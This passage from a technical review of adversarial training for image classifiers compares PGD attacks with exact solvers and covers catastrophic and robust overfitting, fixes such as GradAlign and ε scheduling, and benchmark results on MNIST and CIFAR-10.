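Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) provide stronger evidence against the conjecture in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, with a wider range of attacks. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with ε = 0.4, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They attacked the networks with PGD, APGD (a version of PGD that adapts its step size) and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

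| Attack | LeNet, MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as in training | 91.42% | 45.00% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 89.14% | 45.03% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 84.82% | 42.74% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 85.30% | 43.40% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 steps | 80.42% | 49.41% |

On MNIST, APGD lowered accuracy 4.3 points further than PGD with the same number of steps, although both use only gradients. Square Attack lowered it by another 4.4 points without using gradients. Liu and colleagues fixed PGD's step size at 0.1, a quarter of ε, and PGD might have done better with a different one. With that setting, 100-step PGD overestimated this network's robust accuracy by at least 8.7 points.

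On CIFAR-10, PGD did much better. Taking 100 steps instead of 10 made no difference, APGD gained only 2.3 points, and Square Attack was weaker than PGD. Mądry and colleagues had also found that the losses clustered more tightly on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. One possible reason for the difference is the larger box on MNIST.

### Exact distances in a very small network

Only an exact solver can show how far the best attack falls short of the true worst case. Carlini, Katz and colleagues made one of the first comparisons between an attack and an exact solver in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 hidden units and was 97% accurate. They trained one copy normally and another with PGD adversarial training.

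For ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network choose that class. They first ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which follows gradients but minimises the size of the change instead of fixing ε. They then used Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' exact solver, to check whether a smaller change would work, repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes to find the minimum to within 0.001. The solver finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one.

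The same 35 searches finished on both networks, and these allow the fairest comparison. Each size is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Network | Average size found by the attack | Average true minimum | Average improvement per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.180 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

The attack came about equally close to the true minimum perturbation on both networks, which is evidence against false robustness here. If adversarial training had mainly hidden adversarial examples from gradient attacks, the gap should have been wider for the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training also increased the true minimum by a factor of 4.2, though in 7 of the 35 searches the adversarially trained network had the smaller minimum, by 12.8% on average.

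In many searches the gap was much larger than average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below what the attack found. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target class. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient descent starting in the wrong direction and ending in a worse local minimum. A small initial step towards the true solution fixed the problem, but random initial steps did not help much. Restarts may therefore be least useful on the inputs where the attack does worst.

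These distances are for one small network and a different attack, so they don't translate directly into an error in PGD's robust accuracy. An attack that overestimates a distance by 12% wrongly counts an image as robust only if ε falls between the true distance and the one it found. The error in robust accuracy therefore depends on how many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside the box.

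### Exact robust accuracy

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the error in robust accuracy directly. They wrote the search for an adversarial example as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Suppose that a ReLU unit has input z and output v, and that z always lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Four inequalities and a switch a describe it exactly:

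$$v\ge 0,\qquad v\ge z,\qquad v\le ua,\qquad v\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force v to be zero. If a = 1, the second and fourth force v to equal z. The solver has to search over the settings of the switches, which takes exponential time in the worst case. But a unit that stays on, or stays off, throughout the perturbation box needs no switch. In a PGD-trained convolutional network with 4,804 units, an average of only 546 units per image needed one.

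Tjeng and colleagues gave the solver up to 20 minutes for each image. If it finished on every image, the result is the exact robust accuracy; otherwise it is a range. The table includes two PGD-trained networks and several with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack finds. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images on which PGD failed to find an adversarial example, calculated from Tjeng and colleagues' error rates.

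| Dataset, network and training | ε | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| MNIST, convolutional, PGD | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
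| MNIST, convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 18–23% |

For the fully connected network, which has two hidden layers of 200 units, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. This is the clearest evidence that PGD adversarial training can produce real robustness, at least in a small network with a small ε. (Its training used a larger ε of 0.15 and a penalty on the first layer's weights, so it was not quite the standard recipe.)

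PGD became much less reliable as ε grew. The four certified MNIST rows use the same architecture, and PGD's error rises from 0.3 points at ε = 0.1 to 9.8 points at ε = 0.4. These networks were not trained against PGD and so could not have adapted to its weaknesses, which suggests that a large box is enough to make the search difficult.

The table includes no ordinarily trained network, so it cannot show whether adversarial training itself makes PGD less accurate. At ε = 0.1, PGD missed a similar share of vulnerable images on the fully connected PGD-trained network and on the certified one, though their architectures differ. Neither this result nor the distances that Carlini and colleagues measured suggests that PGD training makes the attack less accurate. The second row is less certain because the solver ran out of time on 3% of the images.

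Tjeng and colleagues also examined which images PGD misses, using one random start per image. It nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but much less often when the distance was just under ε. They suggest that more of the box contains adversarial examples when the distance is small, so a random start is more likely to lead to one. They also point out that a network could appear robust to PGD without being robust if most of its adversarial examples were just inside the edge of the box.

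### Between attack and proof in larger networks

Exact methods have improved greatly since then. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verification tools on shared problems. It had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

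The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. One set of problems came from six image classifiers with certified training. Before the set was made, α,β-CROWN had spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Each network's true robust accuracy is at least the share of images the tool certified, and at most that share plus the share on which it ran out of time.

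| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy without attack | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35–32.36% |

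At ε = 8/255 the ranges are less than 1.4 points wide, so the true worst-case accuracy is known almost exactly. At ε = 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it could still be the more robust of the two. All six networks were trained with methods that make robustness easier to prove. The range would probably be much wider for a large network with standard PGD training.

The competition also gives a rough idea of how well simple attacks do. A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple ran PGD and then tried to prove the property with standard bounds, without splitting into cases. In the main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182 but proved only 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,982, though it entered fewer sets of problems. PGD therefore seems to do well on these problems even without refinements, and the harder task is proving that no counterexample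 exists. However, many of the problems do not involve images, and their authors often chose them for their difficulty.

Two other sets of problems focus on cases where PGD fails. One uses small vision transformers, mostly trained with PGD, and CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255. It includes only images on which PGD found no adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps and which a simple bound could not certify. The other set, SoundnessBench, deliberately includes counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding, to catch tools that wrongly claim a proof. It shows that such counterexamples can exist in real networks, but not that adversarial training alone produces them.

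### How a larger ε changes the outer problem

A larger ε makes the outer minimisation harder too, even if the attack is perfect. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative, so it jumps from one end of the allowed range to the other as θ passes zero. At θ = 0, the slope of the robust loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 with ε = 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 with ε = 1.2. In the second case, the robust loss has its minimum at θ = 0, where the model's output does not depend on its input.

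The same thing happens to any linear classifier without bias terms when the box around an example contains the all-zero input. Every class gets the same score at that input, so the robust loss on the example is at least the log of the number of classes. A classifier that always gives every class the same probability achieves this minimum.

For other models, Liu and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth in the parameters and that its parameter gradient changes smoothly with the input. They prove that the gradient of the robust loss satisfies

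$$\lVert\nabla\rho(\theta_1)-\nabla\rho(\theta_2)\rVert\ \le\ L_{\theta\theta}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x},$$

where the two constants limit how quickly the gradient can change with the parameters and with the input. The first term vanishes as θ₁ and θ₂ come together. The second does not, because two almost identical networks can have worst inputs on opposite sides of the box, a distance of 2ε apart. Liu and colleagues call the resulting jumps "gradient scattering". They occur at the kinks where two peaks tie for the highest loss, and a larger ε allows larger jumps.

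This is only an upper bound, so they also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε from 0 to 8/255 and recorded the first and last 2,000 updates. At the start, a larger ε gave smaller gradients, and the network took longer to leave the region around its initial weights. By the end, the gradient was almost zero after ordinary training, but after adversarial training it was still large and increased with ε, so the parameters were still fluctuating. They saw the same pattern on MNIST.

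The robust loss was also more sharply curved around the final parameters when ε was larger. To test whether changes in the worst input caused this, Liu and colleagues moved the parameters a short distance in two opposite directions and ran PGD at both points. The two attacks found very similar perturbations along a random direction, but along the direction of greatest curvature the perturbations quickly became different and the robust error rose. This fits the theory, although the perturbations came from PGD and may not maximise the loss.

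*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports a similar effect for attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, small changes in the parameters drastically raised the adversarial loss, and the loss surface became rougher as the pixel limit increased from 20 to 120.

### Raising ε gradually

If a large ε makes it hard to leave the starting region, training could begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues increase ε from zero to its target, either linearly or along a cosine curve, and then hold it there. For CIFAR-10, ε reaches 8/255 halfway through training. In a periodic version, they reset ε and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150 of 200, save the network at the end of each period, and average the predictions of the three networks.

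The table compares a constant ε with the linear schedule. "Attacked" is the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks. VGG is an older type of convolutional network.

| Network | Constant ε, no attack | Constant ε, attacked | Linear, no attack | Linear, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.44% | 80.42% | 98.94% | 82.95% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 71.75% | 41.35% | 76.44% | 41.61% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.38% | 42.74% | 81.45% | 44.31% |
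| VGG, three networks | 71.67% | 43.44% | 78.12% | 44.37% |
| ResNet-18, three networks | 79.00% | 49.02% | 79.74% | 49.32% |

The schedule for ε needs no extra computation and usually helps, but the gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 are small. The claim that it is better in all cases is slightly too strong, because the cosine version did 0.2 points worse than a constant ε for a single VGG under one attack. In the periodic version, most of the benefit for ResNet-18 comes from resetting the learning rate and combining three networks, which raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points with a constant ε. The linear schedule added only 0.3 points.

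Scheduling ε helped most where ordinary adversarial training failed. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, Liu and colleagues shrank LeNet to an eighth or a quarter of its usual width. Training failed to converge with a constant ε, but the same networks reached competitive robust accuracy with either schedule. They were therefore large enough to be robust, and the failure came from the path that training took. Gradually raising the learning rate instead worked less well in the full-sized network. It sometimes gave good results but sometimes failed to converge at higher final rates.

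## Results of adversarial training on image benchmarks

Full-sized image classifiers fail most severely when the training attack takes a single step. The network can then appear almost perfectly robust to that attack but have no robustness to one with more steps. PGD training with seven or ten steps usually avoids this failure, but it has other weaknesses, some of which have little to do with the attack.

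### Training on one-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It classified 90.3% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The network could be more accurate under FGSM than on unperturbed images because FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label. The network can therefore learn to infer the label from the perturbation, an effect known as "label leaking". Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces.

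PGD examples made for an independently trained copy of the network also reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.0%, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. When both networks had trained on PGD examples, the original network's accuracy on examples made for the copy was 64.2%.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that a network trained on FGSM examples first becomes moderately robust to PGD, then loses all of that robustness within a couple of epochs. They named this failure "catastrophic overfitting". Accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones.

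The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The PGD test used 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
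| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Starting FGSM from a random point in the perturbation box seemed to prevent the collapse, and training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. But the collapse returned with a step size of 16/255, which always moves each pixel to the edge of its allowed range.

Accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so Wong and colleagues also measured the true value for two small MNIST networks, using the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained the networks with ε = 0.3 but measured at ε = 0.1, because the exact method was too slow at ε = 0.3. True robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training from a random start and 96.7% after PGD training. Training with a one-step attack like FGSM can therefore produce real robustness, at least on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

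### Why one step stops working

FGSM finds the worst input if the loss gradient is the same everywhere in the perturbation box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how far a network departs from this with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

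where η is a random point in the box. The alignment is 1 if the gradient always points the same way, and about 0 if gradients at different points are nearly at right angles.

A ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 lost its robustness to PGD around epoch 23. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so one gradient step was nearly as effective as many. Within an epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

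A one-dimensional example shows how both accuracies can change at once. Let δ lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss of a two-class network be

$$\ell(\delta)=\max\big(0,\ 0.3+2\delta-4\max(0,\delta-0.5)\big).$$

The loss is 0.3 at δ = 0, rises to 1.3 at δ = 0.5, and falls to 0.3 at δ = 1. FGSM follows the upward slope at zero and jumps to δ = 1, where the network is still correct. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the peak in two steps, where the loss is above log 2 and the network is therefore wrong.

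Training on the FGSM point only requires a low loss at δ = 1. The network can become robust by flattening the loss all the way to that point, but it can also meet the requirement without becoming robust, by letting the loss rise and then fall before that point. Wong and colleagues found signs of this second behavior in a collapsed network. PGD perturbations of a healthy network mostly pushed pixels to the edge of the allowed range, whereas those of the collapsed network more often stopped short of it.

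Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the collapse does not require a deep network by reproducing it with a single convolutional layer of four filters at ε = 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector, which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels and so amplifies small noise. The noise switches many ReLU units on or off and changes the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

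Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested Wong and colleagues' suggestion that random starts help by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. They trained with a version of PGD that always ended at a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, which removes most of that variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for standard PGD. They argue instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, because some steps begin on one side of the box and end before reaching the other. With a step of 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.89ε, or 7/255 when ε is 8/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts.

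A shorter step reduces the chance of overshooting a bend in the loss, but training still fails once ε is large enough. Random starts raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255.

### Keeping the gradient aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a more direct remedy, GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at the original image and at a random point in the box, multiplied by a constant. It discourages curvature in the loss inside the box, so that a single gradient step remains a good attack.

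The table shows averages over five runs on CIFAR-10, with the same ε in training and testing.

| Training | ε = 8/255, no attack | ε = 8/255, PGD | ε = 16/255, no attack | ε = 16/255, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
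| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both sizes and in further tests up to ε = 32/255. This is good evidence that bending of the loss causes the collapse and does not just accompany it. However, GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower, which is about six passes per update by the earlier count. Two-step PGD needs only three and was slightly more robust at ε = 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also chose the strength of the penalty using test images, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

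On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, plain FGSM training did not collapse at ε = 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. FGSM with a random start collapsed at 6/255, with 0.1% accuracy under PGD compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM. This is the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Each ImageNet result comes from a single random seed, so chance may explain the difference.

### Whether multi-step training collapses too

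PGD training can collapse when it uses a few large steps. At ε = 16/255, the two-step version, with steps of 8/255, averaged 9.9% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. The ten-step version used steps of 3.2/255, and its robust accuracy varied by only half a point.

"Free" adversarial training, a faster variant that uses each gradient to update both the perturbation and the network, also collapsed at ε = 16/255. It updates each perturbation many times, but every step is as long as ε. Step length therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps, as one would expect if the attack fails because its steps are too long to follow the curvature of the loss.

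At ε = 8/255, ordinary PGD training appears safe from collapse. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that training on CIFAR-10 collapsed after 19 epochs with FGSM but did not collapse with multi-step PGD, and *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) found seven-step PGD training stable for 200 epochs. *SORA* (2026) describes the collapse as more common in single-step training but does not limit it to that case. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also produced it with a one-step attack other than FGSM. Adding more noise to the attack delays the collapse but does not rule it out. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that N-FGSM, which adds noise in this way, still collapses at larger ε.

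### Recent explanations of the collapse

Gradient alignment describes how the loss changes around an image, but it does not explain why training fails to restore that alignment. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training, along with a running average over roughly the last 2,000 updates. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy without an attack rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

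Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but the network lost about 70–77% of its robustness. Because the loss under FGSM barely changes in this direction, its gradient does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones.

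One possible remedy for collapse is to reset the network to its averaged weights whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points. Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset does not work with plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

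A short PGD attack can completely fail to detect the collapse. Under three PGD steps of 2/255, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86%, while ten steps showed that the network was failing. Someone who checks a training run with a weak multi-step attack may therefore see an improvement just as the network loses its robustness.

Other recent papers focus on different aspects of catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links it to gradients that become concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM changes every pixel by the full allowance, however small its gradient, so its step matches the gradient's direction poorly when the gradient is concentrated. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to the trigger in a backdoored network, a pattern the network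 has learned to associate with a particular output. The comparison fits the label leaking in Mądry and colleagues' network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. These accounts could all be true, but none can yet be used to predict which training runs will collapse.

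The best one-step methods now match multi-step training. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, for ResNet-18-type networks with ε = 8/255. The first six rows are averages from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026). LIET is a one-step method from 2025.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
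| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which usually comes before the collapse. The fairest comparison for the one-step methods is PGD with averaged weights, because fast training protocols usually average weights too. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised the accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points without changing the attack, far more than the difference between averaged PGD and the best one-step method. Once the collapse is under control, a more accurate inner maximisation seems to matter less than how training handles the weights.

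### Networks that predict a single class

Small networks collapse in a different way under PGD training. Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST networks of increasing size, beginning with convolutional layers of only two and four filters. Ordinary training produced accurate classifiers even at small sizes, but after PGD training at ε = 0.3, the small networks assigned every image to the same class. An attack cannot change a constant prediction, so it can be the best available solution for a network that cannot separate the perturbation boxes.

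On CIFAR-10, making a PGD-trained network ten times wider raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% without an attack and from 43.7% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The robust loss on the training examples also fell as width increased. The small gain in robust accuracy suggests that capacity was not the main limit for the wider network.

A network can end up predicting a single class even when it is large enough to become robust. The narrow MNIST networks of Liu and colleagues failed to train at a fixed ε but became robust when ε rose gradually. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also raised ε gradually on SVHN to keep training from ending in a constant classifier. Even with this precaution, all five of their ResNet-18 runs with "free" training at ε = 12/255 predicted a single class. Ten-step PGD training gave the same architecture 38.3% robust accuracy, so a lack of capacity cannot have been the cause.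 Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues tested may also have been capable of better solutions than training found.

### Noisy gradients in the outer minimisation

The parameter updates can also cause problems, even when the attack works well. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, measured the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the network's parameters. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradient's average length over training was 4.3 without an attack and 10.0 with PGD at ε = 8/255. The variance between examples was 118 without an attack, 185 at ε = 8/255 and 254 at ε = 10/255. When they cut the learning rate late in training, both quantities fell in ordinary training, as expected when training settles near a minimum, but rose in adversarial training.

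High variance means that an update can help some examples while hurting others. Dabouei and colleagues therefore limited how much any one example could contribute. If gᵢ is the parameter gradient for example i, their method, ENGM, multiplies it by

$$w_i=\min\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\lVert g_i\rVert},\,1\Big),$$

so that no gradient is longer than α. They set α = 5 for ResNet-18. All the networks in the table trained on the same kind of PGD attack. The last column gives the drop from the best checkpoint to the final one, as a share of the best accuracy.

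| How training limits the gradient | Best accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Drop by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50.87% | 46.77% | 13.2% |
| Limits the average over the batch | 51.88% | 47.59% | 10.1% |
| Rescales every example to a fixed length | 50.05% | 46.54% | 12.0% |
| Limits each example, fast approximation | 52.19% | 48.06% | 6.5% |
| Limits each example exactly | 53.04% | 49.24% | 3.9% |

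(For the last row, Dabouei and colleagues give a final accuracy of 52.76%, which would make the drop only 0.5%. One of the two figures is presumably a misprint.)

Changing only the updates improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points. The exact method made each update more than eight times slower, but the approximation added only about 25% to the time per update. In a larger network that already used a strong training method, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with the approximation and to 57.5% with the exact method.

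Dabouei and colleagues conclude that ordinary stochastic gradient descent is poorly suited to adversarial training. Their results support this, but the gain could have another cause. Limiting long gradients also reduces the influence of unusually hard images, and a network may do better on new images if it fits those hard ones less closely. Comparing the two methods' robust loss on the training set would show whether ENGM minimises it better or mainly improves generalisation. The much smaller drop by the end of training suggests that generalisation is at least part of the explanation.

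### What stronger attacks did to PGD-trained networks

Before 2020, researchers often tested new defences with PGD attacks whose settings they chose themselves, so a poor choice could make a weak defence look strong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a standard test. It combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, Square Attack, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. A defence can block one attack without being robust. For example, overconfidence weakens the cross-entropy gradient, which can make the first attack fail, but it doesn't block Square Attack in the same way because Square Attack doesn't use gradients.

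Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, often by more than ten points. The drop was much smaller for PGD training. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion's summary, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 fell by 2 to 3 points for many models that earlier papers had tested with standard PGD. Standard PGD training was the most robust method apart from versions that used additional unlabelled images, and papers claiming that other defences beat it had overestimated those defences' robustness.

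PGD is a usable approximation in training, even though it misses some errors, because a drop of 2 or 3 points is much smaller than the collapse to zero that exposes false robustness in FGSM-trained networks. Some of the drop may also come from the choice of loss. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that attacking with cross-entropy alone overestimates robust accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10, even with a good search.

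PGD approximates the worst-case attack less well as ε grows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their GradAlign networks with AutoAttack and with a PGD attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 47.6% under PGD and 44.5% under AutoAttack. At ε = 16/255, it was 28.9% under PGD and 20.6% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed errors on more than 8% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues saw the same trend when they compared PGD with an exact solver on MNIST.

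### Robust overfitting

A network can minimize the robust loss on its training set and still fail on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at ε = 8/255 and reduced the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction but dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, although the robust loss on the training images was still falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it common in adversarial training, whereas deep networks trained in the standard way suffer surprisingly little from overfitting.

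Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting in that the decline is gradual and the network remains robust on its training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM and GradAlign for up to 200 epochs without a sudden collapse, but robustness on test images still declined slightly after more than 30 epochs, so a remedy for one problem need not help with the other.

*Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) measured training and test accuracy under the same 10-step PGD attack. Its method, FGSM-SDI, learns where to start the one-step attack.

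| Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 63.71% | 53.33% | 10.4 points |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 58.46% | 48.17% | 10.3 points |
| FGSM-SDI | 64.14% | 52.81% | 11.3 points |

The gap is similar for all three, so a better attack during training did not close it. For PGD, test accuracy is 46.7 points below perfect. Errors on the training images account for 36.3 of these points, and the generalisation gap accounts for the other 10.4. Longer PGD training fits the training data better but lowers test accuracy, so improving the fit is not enough.

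In experiments by Dabouei and colleagues, the problem was more severe on harder data sets. With standard updates, accuracy fell between the best checkpoint and the last by 13% of its best value on CIFAR-10, 21% on CIFAR-100 and 26% on Tiny ImageNet. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small changes to its weights as well as its inputs, reduced these drops to 5%, 7% and 11% when combined with TRADES.

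Researchers still dispute whether the drop is purely a matter of generalisation. Robey and colleagues attribute it to the attack's choice of loss function, and the drop was much smaller with their BETA training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* instead attributes both kinds of overfitting to networks losing features that classes share. Keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy avoids most of the drop, but it doesn't remove the gap in accuracy between training and test images.

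### The current benchmark record

If limited data causes part of the gap, more images should help, and the history of RobustBench suggests that they do. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on it at ε = 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. The top-ranked model is a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). It has 94 layers, each 16 times as wide as in a standard residual network. In 2024, they reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44–50% for the PGD-trained ResNet-18 networks above.

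Earlier entries help separate the effects of data, size and architecture. Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 100 million synthetic images and reached 58.5%. The same approach reached 66.1% with a much larger WideResNet-70-16. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues used this larger architecture with images from a better generative model and reached 70.7%. Peng and colleagues redesigned the architecture and raised this to 71.1%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists the last three figures. In these comparisons, additional data and larger networks contributed much more than the change in architecture.

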